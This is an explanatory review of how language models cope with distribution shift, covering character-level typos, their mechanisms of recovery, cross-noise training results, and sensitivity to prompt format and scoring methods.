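# Whether out-of-distribution robustness results on corrupted text generalise to changes of style, format and domain

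## What do "out-of-distribution" and "distribution shift" mean for text?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A *distribution shift* is any systematic difference between the reference data and the data a model later receives, and input that differs in this way is called *out-of-distribution* (OOD). For example, developers mostly test language models on exam questions with correct spelling, a fixed layout and a known answer, but users misspell words, paste in odd layouts, write in dialect and ask about subjects the tests left out. Many researchers produce OOD text by adding typos to clean text, because a program can do it in seconds and the right answers stay the same.

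A distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome. A text distribution is like a source from which one draws texts at random. Random draws from a newspaper archive, for example, would often produce match reports and almost never sonnets. A text is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the reference data, usually the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. Strictly, the term describes where a text came from, not what it looks like. The sentence "The match ended in a draw" could come from the archive or from a novel, and a reader could not tell which from the wording alone.

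### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as any difference between training and test in p(x, y), the joint probability of an input x and its correct output y. This probability is the product of p(x), how often an input occurs, and p(y | x), how likely each output is for that input.

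In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Questions may be worded differently or come in different proportions, but the same question still has the same answer. In a label shift, the distribution of correct outputs, p(y), changes while p(x | y) stays the same. After a product recall, for example, the share of angry reviews might rise from one in five to four in five, while angry reviews still read the same way. In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input calls for a different output. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States.

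The names vary between papers. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) use them as above. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a widely used classification of such studies, calls a change in p(y | x) "label shift", while the other two call it "concept shift".

Typos, new layouts and changes of register are all meant to be covariate shifts. A change of subject is often one too, but it can also bring a concept shift. In an example from the 2022 classification, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review.

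### Out of which distribution?

The reference data for a classifier may be a single file of ten thousand film reviews, whereas those for a large language model are a good part of the internet and have usually not been published. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and OOD as blurry for this reason. Web text contains many misspellings, so a misspelt question may not be OOD for a model that learned from the web. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the category "assumed shift" for studies that presume a difference between training and test data without checking it, sometimes because nobody outside the company could check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can also look robust because the benchmark resembles its training data.

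Researchers get around this problem by measuring shift against a smaller body of text that they can inspect. Some use the fine-tuning data, the comparatively small set of examples that teaches an already trained model to follow instructions. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) defines shift as a measurable change in user prompts relative to the prompts in that set. Another approach is to train a small model from scratch on text whose contents are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) does this with machine-written stories free of typos. A third is to treat a sample of ordinary user prompts as the norm. For a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same paper uses an analysis tool that other researchers had fitted to a public collection of chats.

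These substitutes measure different things. Sonnets are rare in chat logs but common on the web, so a method that uses chat logs as its reference may flag a sonnet that the model handles easily. Researchers can support the claim that a model has never been trained on such text only for the small model trained from scratch, which nobody uses in practice.

Shift can also be estimated without access to the reference data, using the probabilities the model assigns to a text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each successive piece of text. If every piece had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used perplexity as a proxy for OOD-ness and checked it on OLMo, a model whose training data are public. Perplexity there tracked how often a statement's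 word sequences occur in the training data. Seegmiller and Preum found it less informative. Prompts from other months, users and places had perplexity close to that of random samples, even where other measures showed a large shift. They suspect that broad pretraining lowers the perplexity of shifted text. Perplexity may register unusual wording better than a change in what people ask for, which would make it a convenient measure for typos but a poor one for many other kinds of shift.

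### One question, seven changes

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word. The table uses one of their definitions, "a young swan", as an exam question. The misspellings come from their paper, and the other versions were written for illustration.

| Change | The question afterwards | What should stay the same | Can a rule produce it? |
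|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | What is the name for a young swan? (A) gosling (B) cygnet (C) leveret (D) fawn | – | – |
| Character noise | What is the name for a youneg s5wan? | The intended words and the answer | Yes |
| Word change | What is the term for a juvenile swan? | The meaning and the answer | Partly, from a list of synonyms |
| Paraphrase | A swan that has not yet grown up goes by what name? | The meaning and the answer | Seldom; a person or a model writes it |
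| Format | QUESTION: What is the name for a young swan? 1) gosling; 2) cygnet; 3) leveret; 4) fawn | Every word of the question, and the answer, though its label goes from B to 2 | Yes |
| Style or dialect | Pray, what doth one call a swan of tender years? | The content and the answer | Partly |
| Domain | Which vitamin does a patient with scurvy lack? (A) vitamin A (B) vitamin C (C) vitamin D (D) vitamin K | The task: choose the correct option | No; someone has to find or write the questions |
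| Natural change in prompts | crossword, 6 letters, baby swan? one word only, no explanation | The user's wish for a correct answer | No; only records of real use show it |

Character noise is useful to experimenters because they can control its severity. Two of the eight words in the misspelt question contain a typo, so the severity is 25%, and the program could as easily make it 5% or 75%. The correct answer also nearly always stays the same. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions altered by typos, deleted function words, merged words or split words. GPT-5 found that five failed this test, typically where the change had damaged a phrase such as "greater than".

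Rewording takes more work. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) replaces words with controlled synonyms and rearranges sentences according to their grammatical structure, so that each new sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write their paraphrases and asked people to rate a sample. They acknowledge that a model's paraphrase may make the language more regular and the question easier.

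Rules can partly imitate a change of style. The test suite *aiXamine* (2025) includes sentences in which a program has swapped single words ("do" becomes "doth"), alongside paraphrases of whole sentences into another style. Haller and colleagues used a program that reverses the order of clauses, like Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*. Neither produces text that comes close to how a speaker of a dialect writes.

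Domain is the loosest of these terms. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* states that it has no precise definition and describes it as covering both topic and style. Separating the two helps in interpreting a model's errors. The archaic swan question has the same answer as the clean one, so the clean question serves as its control. The scurvy question has a different answer and requires different knowledge. A model that gets it wrong may be confused by unfamiliar text or may not know about vitamins, and a fall in accuracy does not show which.

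Natural shifts in prompts usually combine several of these changes. Seegmiller and Preum grouped a large public collection of prompts by month, by type of user and by place, and compared the groups using MAUVE, a similarity score between 0 and 1 on which low values mean a large shift. Random samples of the collection scored 0.96 against each other. Groups from different periods averaged 0.54, and groups from different places averaged 0.05. In a small sample that they read, later prompts tended to be longer and to give more explicit instructions about format, which are changes that a typo generator would not produce.

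### What a typo does before the model reads the text

Tokenisation cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens, and a language model receives a number for each token rather than the letters themselves. Common words are usually a single token. In the example from Tsuji and colleagues, "young" is one token, while "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". A human reader sees a slightly misspelled "young", but the model receives the token for the pronoun "you" followed by a fragment, and must infer from context that neither belongs there.

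A typo introduces a wrong letter and also breaks the word into pieces. To separate these effects, Tsuji and colleagues built a second set of inputs with correct spelling but extra splits, such as "y" and "oung", so that both sets had the same number of tokens. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better when the tokeniser leaves every word of the input whole. Correctly spelt words can be split too, as when "Ostriches" becomes four pieces. Splitting is therefore one plausible way that results on typos could carry over to other shifts, since archaic words and medical terms are also likely to be split. It would not help much with predicting the effect of a new layout, which leaves most words, and hence most of their tokens, unchanged.

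### Staying accurate and noticing the change

OOD robustness is a model's ability to keep its accuracy, or keep giving the same answers, under a shift. OOD detection means scoring each input to indicate whether it comes from a different source. Studies often conflate the two, although they are measured separately and a model can do well at one and fail at the other.

The most common measure of robustness is the drop in accuracy. If a model gets 90 of 100 clean questions right and 81 of the misspelt ones, its accuracy has dropped by 9 percentage points, or by 10% of its original score. Papers report both forms. They also differ in what they average. Romanou and colleagues report, for each group of changes, the drop under the most damaging change, which makes their figures larger than the group average would be.

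Output consistency measures whether a model's answers agree with each other, whether or not they are correct. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of questions on which the model gives equivalent answers to every version. Suppose a model answers ten questions and misses numbers 1 and 2 in the clean version and numbers 3 and 4 in the misspelt one. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so there is no drop, but four answers have changed and its consistency is 60%. A model that always picks option B would be perfectly consistent. Each additional version is another chance for the answers to disagree, so a consistency of 60% over the 24 versions used in that paper is a much better result than 60% over two.

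The standard measure for detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explains it as a probability, here the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. If four in-distribution texts score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three OOD texts score 4, 5 and 7, the OOD text scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

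A detector also needs a threshold, which determines its false alarm rate, the share of in-distribution inputs it flags. With a threshold of 3.5, the detector in the example catches all three OOD texts but also flags one in four ordinary texts. At 6.5, it raises no false alarms but catches only one of the three OOD texts. When OOD inputs are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 10 of 1,000 messages are OOD, a 5% false alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms and the detector can catch at most 10 OOD messages.

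These detection measures don't take into account whether the model answers correctly. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) give the best possible OOD score as the ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), the probability of the input under the new source divided by its probability under the old one, which does not depend on the model's errors. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), an experiment on models for tabular data, a concept shift changed the correct labels but not the inputs. Accuracy collapsed, but the detector, which used only the inputs, flagged nothing unusual except on one dataset where the procedure had also slightly changed the inputs. A shift in the proportions of the labels hardly affected accuracy, yet the detector flagged it wherever it changed the inputs substantially. Detecting corrupted text doesn't necessarily prevent errors either. In the experiments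 of Suresh and colleagues, GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy on a large set of exam questions fell from 91.26% to 86.45% when 5% of the words had typos, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected them.

Researchers do not all agree on what a detector should flag. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) treats changes of style and domain as a matter for robustness, because the possible labels stay the same, and reserves detection for inputs whose correct label did not exist in training. By that standard, a detector should not flag the misspelt swan question, and the model should answer "cygnet". Some benchmarks, however, count corrupted text as a target for detection. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) argues that no detector can work for arbitrary shifts without some assumption about which shift will occur.

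The ratio given by Paplhám and colleagues also depends on the type of shift, because p_ood is its numerator. If typos are replaced by verse or medical notes, the best score is a different function. A practical detector might still do well on all three, and a model might still stay accurate under all these shifts. Whether either is possible has to be tested, and experiments with typos alone cannot settle it. Accuracy and detection raise separate questions. The first is whether models that cope well with misspelt questions also cope well with new layouts, registers and subjects. The second is whether a detection score that rises with the number of typos also rises for those other changes.

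## How do typos and other character noise affect language models?

Typos reduce the accuracy of most language models, including recent commercial ones. When one word in ten is misspelt, accuracy falls by between zero and about 30 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and how the researchers made the typos.

### How researchers make typos

Character noise is popular for practical reasons. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, called synthetic noise suboptimal, but used it because it was easy to obtain and let them control the kind and number of errors. Researchers who use real messages have to collect and label them, and can't control how many typos they contain.

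Most programs that add typos swap two adjacent letters ("cygnet" becomes "cynget"), replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("cygbet"), delete a letter ("cynet") or insert one ("cyghnet"). Some scramble all the letters between the first and the last ("cnegyt"). Others change capitals, which may do little harm. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose and found no measurable loss when the whole text was in lower case. Typos lowered the scores of the more accurate models by between 1.3 and 26 points. The study did not test a stray capital inside a word ("cYgnet"), which is more likely to change how the word splits into tokens.

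More careful programs imitate how people type. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built one called MulTypo, which uses the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It picks long words more often than short ones, places errors towards the middle or end of a word, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. English-speaking raters judged an average of 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 when a program applied the same operations without the keyboard rules. The rules brought no improvement in Arabic.

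The assumption that typos leave the right answer unchanged fails for numbers. In an example from Heigold and colleagues, swapping characters turned a price of $10.74 into $1.074. Changing a number in an arithmetic problem changes the answer, and the original number often can't be recovered from the text. Zhao and colleagues therefore prevented MulTypo from changing digits or number words. Not every study takes this precaution, which matters when interpreting some of the largest losses reported below.

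### Natural typos

The comparison of synthetic and natural typos goes back to Belinkov and Bisk's *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017). They collected errors from Wikipedia's edit histories and from the writing of language learners, and inserted them into clean sentences. In a sample of about 40 German errors, 34% were phonetic, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% were missing letters. Swapped letters were much rarer. Their synthetic noise was made by swapping letters, scrambling them or replacing them with neighbouring keys, so it left out the two most common kinds of natural error in the sample.

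Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, built a similar collection, WikiTypo, for six languages. Their program compares successive versions of Wikipedia articles and keeps pairs of words that differ by a single character, which produced 9,370 pairs in English and 15,000 in German. Some of these are grammatical errors rather than typing slips. In French, for example, "veux" becomes "veut", which is spelt correctly but is the wrong form of the verb, so the spelling alone doesn't reveal the error.

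Zhao and colleagues compared three sources of typos on one model, Gemma 3 4B, in four languages and five tasks. On maths problems with 40% of the words misspelt, the model scored 26.0 with crude random typos, 36.2 with typos from WikiTypo and 42.7 with typos from MulTypo, perhaps partly because MulTypo protects numbers. Across all five tasks and three severities (the share of words misspelt), MulTypo did the least damage in 12 of 15 comparisons. WikiTypo did less damage than crude typos in seven of ten comparisons at the two lower severities, but more damage in four of the five tasks at 70%. The same severity can therefore do different amounts of damage in studies that use different typos.

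### How much accuracy typos cost

Performance losses can be modest when roughly one word in eight contains a natural typo. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned nine multilingual models, with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, and found average losses of 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points. The models lost less than one point when sorting requests by purpose, but 4 to 6.5 points when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The second task has longer inputs, so each example contained more typos. For a third task, finding names, the researchers used keyboard noise because Wikipedia's editors rarely misspell names. The overall averages therefore mix natural and synthetic errors.

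Zhao and colleagues tested 18 newer models from three families, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. They put typos only in the test questions, not the instructions. The Qwen models' judgements of whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed when 10% of the words contained typos. In maths, the Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 to 33 at a severity of 40%, even though the numbers were not corrupted. The table gives the losses by language at 10%, as a share of the clean score and averaged over tasks. A negative figure is an improvement.

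| Language | Script | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | Latin | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | Latin | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

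Overall, typos reduce performance most in Hindi, Bengali and Russian. Zhao and colleagues explain this by the amount of training data and the models' familiarity with the script. But models lose little in Greek, which has its own script, and Qwen loses less in Russian than in English. Not all the languages appear in the same tests, so small differences between rows mean little. The choice of typos can even reverse the ranking. With WikiTypo, most of the models that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested lost more in English than in any other language on the sentence-judgement task. The researchers attribute this to the number of typos and the types of words affected.

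Typos can lower the accuracy of even frontier models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 400 questions from four tests, both clean and with typos in 10% of the words. With reasoning off, the model answered 363 clean questions correctly, 343 with swapped letters and 326 with neighbouring-key errors. With reasoning set to high, the figures were 362, 327 and 303. The loss from neighbouring-key errors was therefore 22 questions larger with reasoning. Of these 22, 17 came from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a text. On questions about everyday physics, reasoning halved the loss. With 100 questions per test, the sample is too small to conclude that reasoning makes models more fragile in general.

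GPT-5.4's maths score fell by 15 to 23 points when letters or digits were out of order. Zhu and colleagues allowed typos in numbers, which can change the question, so some of those errors are not failures of the model. In four smaller models, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when a typo affected a number, against 33% when it did not. With neighbouring-key errors at 10%, three of those four models lost more on the everyday-physics questions than on maths.

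Typos make other recent models less accurate too. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), altering the individual letters that make up Korean syllable blocks reduced the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B more than deleting the spaces between words did.

Larger models tend to resist typos better than smaller ones of the same family, but size is not a reliable predictor across families. Among the Gemma models in the multilingual study, the relative loss at 10% fell from 9.9% in the smallest to 3.7% in the largest, while the Qwen models showed no such trend. *LANTERN* (2026), a study of small open models, found no clear link between size and resistance to typos. Accuracy on clean text doesn't reliably predict resistance either. In the study of 41 models, Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text but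 lost nearly nine times as much to typos as Qwen2.5-7B.

### How a model recovers a misspelt word

A model can recover a misspelt word only if the text still contains enough information to identify it, as English text usually does. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) studied the effect of losing the order of a word's inner letters, so that "form" and "from" look the same. Of about 1.1 million distinct words in a large collection of British English, only 1,372 became indistinguishable from another word. They then hid these words in 2.5 million sentences, and BERT, an older language model, chose the right candidate 96.6% of the time. However, the rest of each sentence was clean. When half the words contain typos, the context needed to identify each word is damaged too.

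A typo typically splits a familiar word into several tokens, which the model must also make sense of. The number of tokens matters less than one might expect. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models correctly spelt maths problems with every character as a separate token. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. Smaller models lost more accuracy, and the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

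The same researchers then inserted an invisible character after every visible one, which is far heavier noise than ordinary typing produces. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 88.5% of the problems, down from 94.4%, but Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. When the inserted character was a capital A, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2%. The tokeniser had merged many of the As with neighbouring letters, and when the researchers forced every character into its own token, this extra damage disappeared. Misleading tokens therefore seem to do more harm than small ones. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Its maths accuracy was 95% on clean text, 91% with errors typical of text-scanning software and 79% with swapped letters, even though the scanning errors split words into more tokens than the swaps did.

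The repair takes place in the model's layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token, partly through attention, which draws in information from earlier tokens. Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons, the individual units within a layer, that were more active for misspelt words than for either clean words or correctly spelt words split into the same number of tokens. In the Gemma 2 models, many of these neurons were in the early layers, which combine neighbouring tokens into words. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, many were in the late layers. All the models also had many in the middle layers, which draw on the wider context.

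The model apparently uses these neurons to process ordinary words as well as to recover misspelt ones. When Tsuji and colleagues switched off the most responsive 0.5% in the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy on misspelt definitions fell from 86% to 73%, and accuracy on clean definitions fell further, from 100% to 84%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made little difference.

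Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, traced how the effects of an error spread through a model's layers. They ran a model on a corrupted input, replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from the clean version, and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. In a ten-layer model they had trained on number sequences, a replacement at a corrupted position initially had about 20 times the effect of one at a clean position. By the third or fourth layer this had reversed, and near the end almost all of the effect was at the final position, where the model predicts its answer. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift from corrupted to clean positions. The small model had never seen a corrupted sequence in training, so some ability to recover can arise without training on errors.

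Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B maths problems with typos and found that restoring the clean attention pattern helped only if they also restored the clean tokens. Restoring attention alone lowered accuracy further, because the model then drew information from the right places but the tokens there were still corrupted. Restoring the tokens alone recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, and restoring both recovered 71%. These percentages are rough because the experiment used 100 problems.

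The location of a typo also matters. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to maths problems. Typos in the relevant parts lowered scores by 21.0 points, while typos in the irrelevant sentences lowered them by 2.5, which is within the margin of error. A model can often infer a misspelt verb from the surrounding words, but it can't recover a corrupted quantity that appears nowhere else in the problem.

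Asking a model to clean up the text first has mixed results. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0% when it was told to remove the invisible characters, and to 78.8% when it was given a worked example. But when Llama 3.1 8B corrected ordinary typos, its accuracy on reading-comprehension questions fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

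### Predicting failure from the first layer

Garg and Beck also tested whether they could predict from a model's hidden state, before the model wrote anything, that the repair would fail. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the first layer's output at the last position of the prompt. The probe distinguished corrupted prompts that the model would get wrong from those it would get right with an AUROC of 0.749 to 0.797 across the five language models.

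Such a probe could select prompts for a second check. When Garg and Beck flagged the riskiest 10% of prompts, 58% to 77% of those prompts failed, but they accounted for only 16% to 33% of all failures.

These results pool four kinds of corruption at several severities, only the first of which is character noise: scrambled inner letters, deleted words, words replaced by others such as "the" or "of", and inserted irrelevant sentences. More damage makes failure more likely, so part of the probe's score may come from detecting how badly a prompt is damaged. A different probe, which only had to tell corrupted prompts from clean ones, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 from the earliest layers. It is much easier to detect corruption from the hidden state than to predict whether that corruption will cause a failure.

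### Does training on one kind of noise help with another?

The clearest evidence comes from early translation studies. Belinkov and Bisk trained versions of the same translation model on different kinds of noise and tested each version on every kind. The table shows their French-to-English results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Noise in training | Clean test | Swapped letters | Fully scrambled | Neighbouring key | Natural errors |
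|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped letters | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Fully scrambled | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Neighbouring key | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled, key and natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on scrambled words helped the model handle swaps, a milder form of the same noise, but not the reverse. Neither helped with keyboard errors. None of the three kinds of synthetic noise in the table improved the translation of text with natural errors. Heigold and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a program that labels words by their grammatical form. Training on random letter replacements helped with swaps and scrambles, while training on swaps slightly worsened results on replacements.

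Later work found, contrary to earlier results, that synthetic noise can prepare a model for natural typos if it includes the kinds of errors people make. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, left 60% of the words in their training text clean and divided the rest equally between deletions, insertions, replacements and swaps. On German text with as many natural errors as they could insert, BLEU rose from 12.5 to 23.3, compared with 34.2 on clean text. The mixture recovered about half of the loss in German and about a fifth in Czech, with little effect on clean text. Deletions contributed most, and without them the German score dropped to 15.0. Belinkov and Bisk had not trained on deletions, although missing letters made up about a third of their German sample.

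These were small models trained only to translate. Today's language models are trained on web text that already contains many human typos, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is one reason why realistic typos harm them less than crude ones. Further training can still help. When Garg and Beck fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on corrupted text, it became clearly better at finding facts in a passage, but its gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller and less consistent.

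### Layouts and dialects

The way models recover misspelt words gives little reason to expect that this ability will also help with a new layout or a dialect. This is an inference from the mechanism, because the word-recovery experiments tested neither. A new layout leaves the words intact, and the task is instead to identify which part is the question and which parts are the options. A dialect word may be spelt correctly but still be unfamiliar, and a model that treated it as a typo might replace it with a standard word that means something else.

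Karpukhin and colleagues came closest to testing this when they applied their typo-trained models to posts from Reddit. The training made almost no difference. BLEU rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. They point out that the posts contain few misspellings and differ from standard text mainly in their slang, new words, grammar and emoticons. Training on single-letter errors does not help with a stylistic abbreviation such as "catho" for "catholique", because it is too far from the full word. They call the result preliminary because they tried only one mixture of noise. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports more success on the same collection of posts with noise modelled on social media, which recovered part of the lost translation quality.

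## How do changes of format affect language models?

Changing a prompt's layout without changing its words can shift a model's accuracy, in extreme cases by more than 70 percentage points. Some of the largest drops occur because the model does not give its answer in the form the scoring program expects. Layout hardly affects several recent models when prompts are short, but it can still matter a great deal when prompts are very long.

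### What varies in a format shift

Besides the question, a benchmark prompt contains field names such as "Question" and "Answer", separators after them, labels for the answer options and often a few worked examples. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts. It keeps the field names and their order, but varies their capitalisation, the separators, the spacing and the numbering style. "Passage: … Answer: …" and "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …" would count as the same prompt in two formats.

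Other studies vary the character that separates worked examples, or present a document as a table instead of prose. Some vary the answer template, which is the instruction on how to write the answer, for example in JSON. Changing the template changes what the model has to write as well as what it reads.

Changes of format can affect a model even when every word is spelled correctly, because separators and line breaks are tokens too, and the model uses them to find the boundaries between parts of the prompt. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* with a lookup task, in which the prompt lists keys with their values and the model has to return the value for one key. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the character between the entries. Using a line break instead of a space raised the model's attention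 score for the right key by 25%.

A prompt's format also clearly affects the model's internal state. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier on the last hidden state of Llama 2 7B that identified which of ten formats a prompt used with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks they analysed. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets. In nine of eleven small models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. The templates differed in wording as well as layout.

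### Early results with worked examples

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with ten random formats each. The gap between a model's scores with its best and worst formats, which they call the spread, had a median of 7.5 points and reached 76 points for Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5, which they tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

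Tiny edits caused some of the largest differences in accuracy. One task asks which of four types of stereotype a passage contains, so random guessing would give 25%. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In another task, writing "comment" and "answer" in lower case instead of capitals raised accuracy by 10 points.

A format that suited one model did not necessarily suit another. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format about 14% of the time. Comparing models in only one format can therefore rank them wrongly.

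### Newer models

Su and colleagues changed only the character between worked examples, trying 29 punctuation marks and symbols as well as the line break. The table gives the spreads in percentage points on MMLU (exam questions), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
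| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

A spread depends only on the best and worst scores, so a single odd character can make it large. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored between 79.0% and 81.4% with 29 of the 30 characters, and 65.0% with the question mark. GPT-4o's spread on MMLU was 45.6 points, but 28 of its 30 scores lay between 61.0% and 78.6%. Llama 3.1 70B was more clearly sensitive to the choice of character in general, since its CommonsenseQA scores were scattered between 35% and 75%.

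Telling the model which character separates the examples helps on average. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's mean score on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%, but the individual scores also became more spread out, ranging from 28.0% to 74.4%.

Answer templates can have even larger effects. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on seven question-answering tasks with five templates: the bare answer, JSON, labelled fields, labelled fields between markers, and reasoning followed by an answer. The index, which is the spread in scores across the five templates, averaged 76.3 points over the tasks for Phi-4, 55.4 for Gemma 2 9B, 22.1 for Mistral 7B and 2.4 for Qwen2.5 72B.

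More recent models have been steadier, at least when the prompt is short and only the layout of the input changes. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models with the same content laid out as plain lines, prose, a table and markdown, which marks headings and bullets with symbols. In one experiment, the models wrote an essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Switching the rules from plain lines to markdown changed the share they followed by about five percentage points at most. Gemini did much worse with prose and tables. With 80 rules, the share it followed was 10.7 points lower in prose and 15.0 points lower in a table than in plain lines, often because it returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay.

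In Eliav's other experiment, the models looked up facts in an invented reference work. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in every layout. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38% right from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other layouts. The plain version was the shortest, so length can't explain the gap. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text (87%) and worst with markdown and prose (67%). Each figure comes from 20 questions asked three times. In three out of four of its errors with markdown, Sonnet declined to answer for lack of information, so part of the difference is in how willing the model was to answer.

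### How much of this comes from the scoring?

Scoring programs usually check for an answer in a fixed form. If a model writes "cygnet" where the program checks for "B", the program marks it wrong even though the answer is correct. A new layout can lower the score just by changing how the model phrases its answers.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection on seven models and six benchmarks, with 12 templates that varied both wording and layout. It compared the usual scoring methods with a judge, a second language model that checks each answer against the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with the usual method and half a point with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. In maths,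 a program that recognised equivalent formulas gave nearly the same results as the judge.

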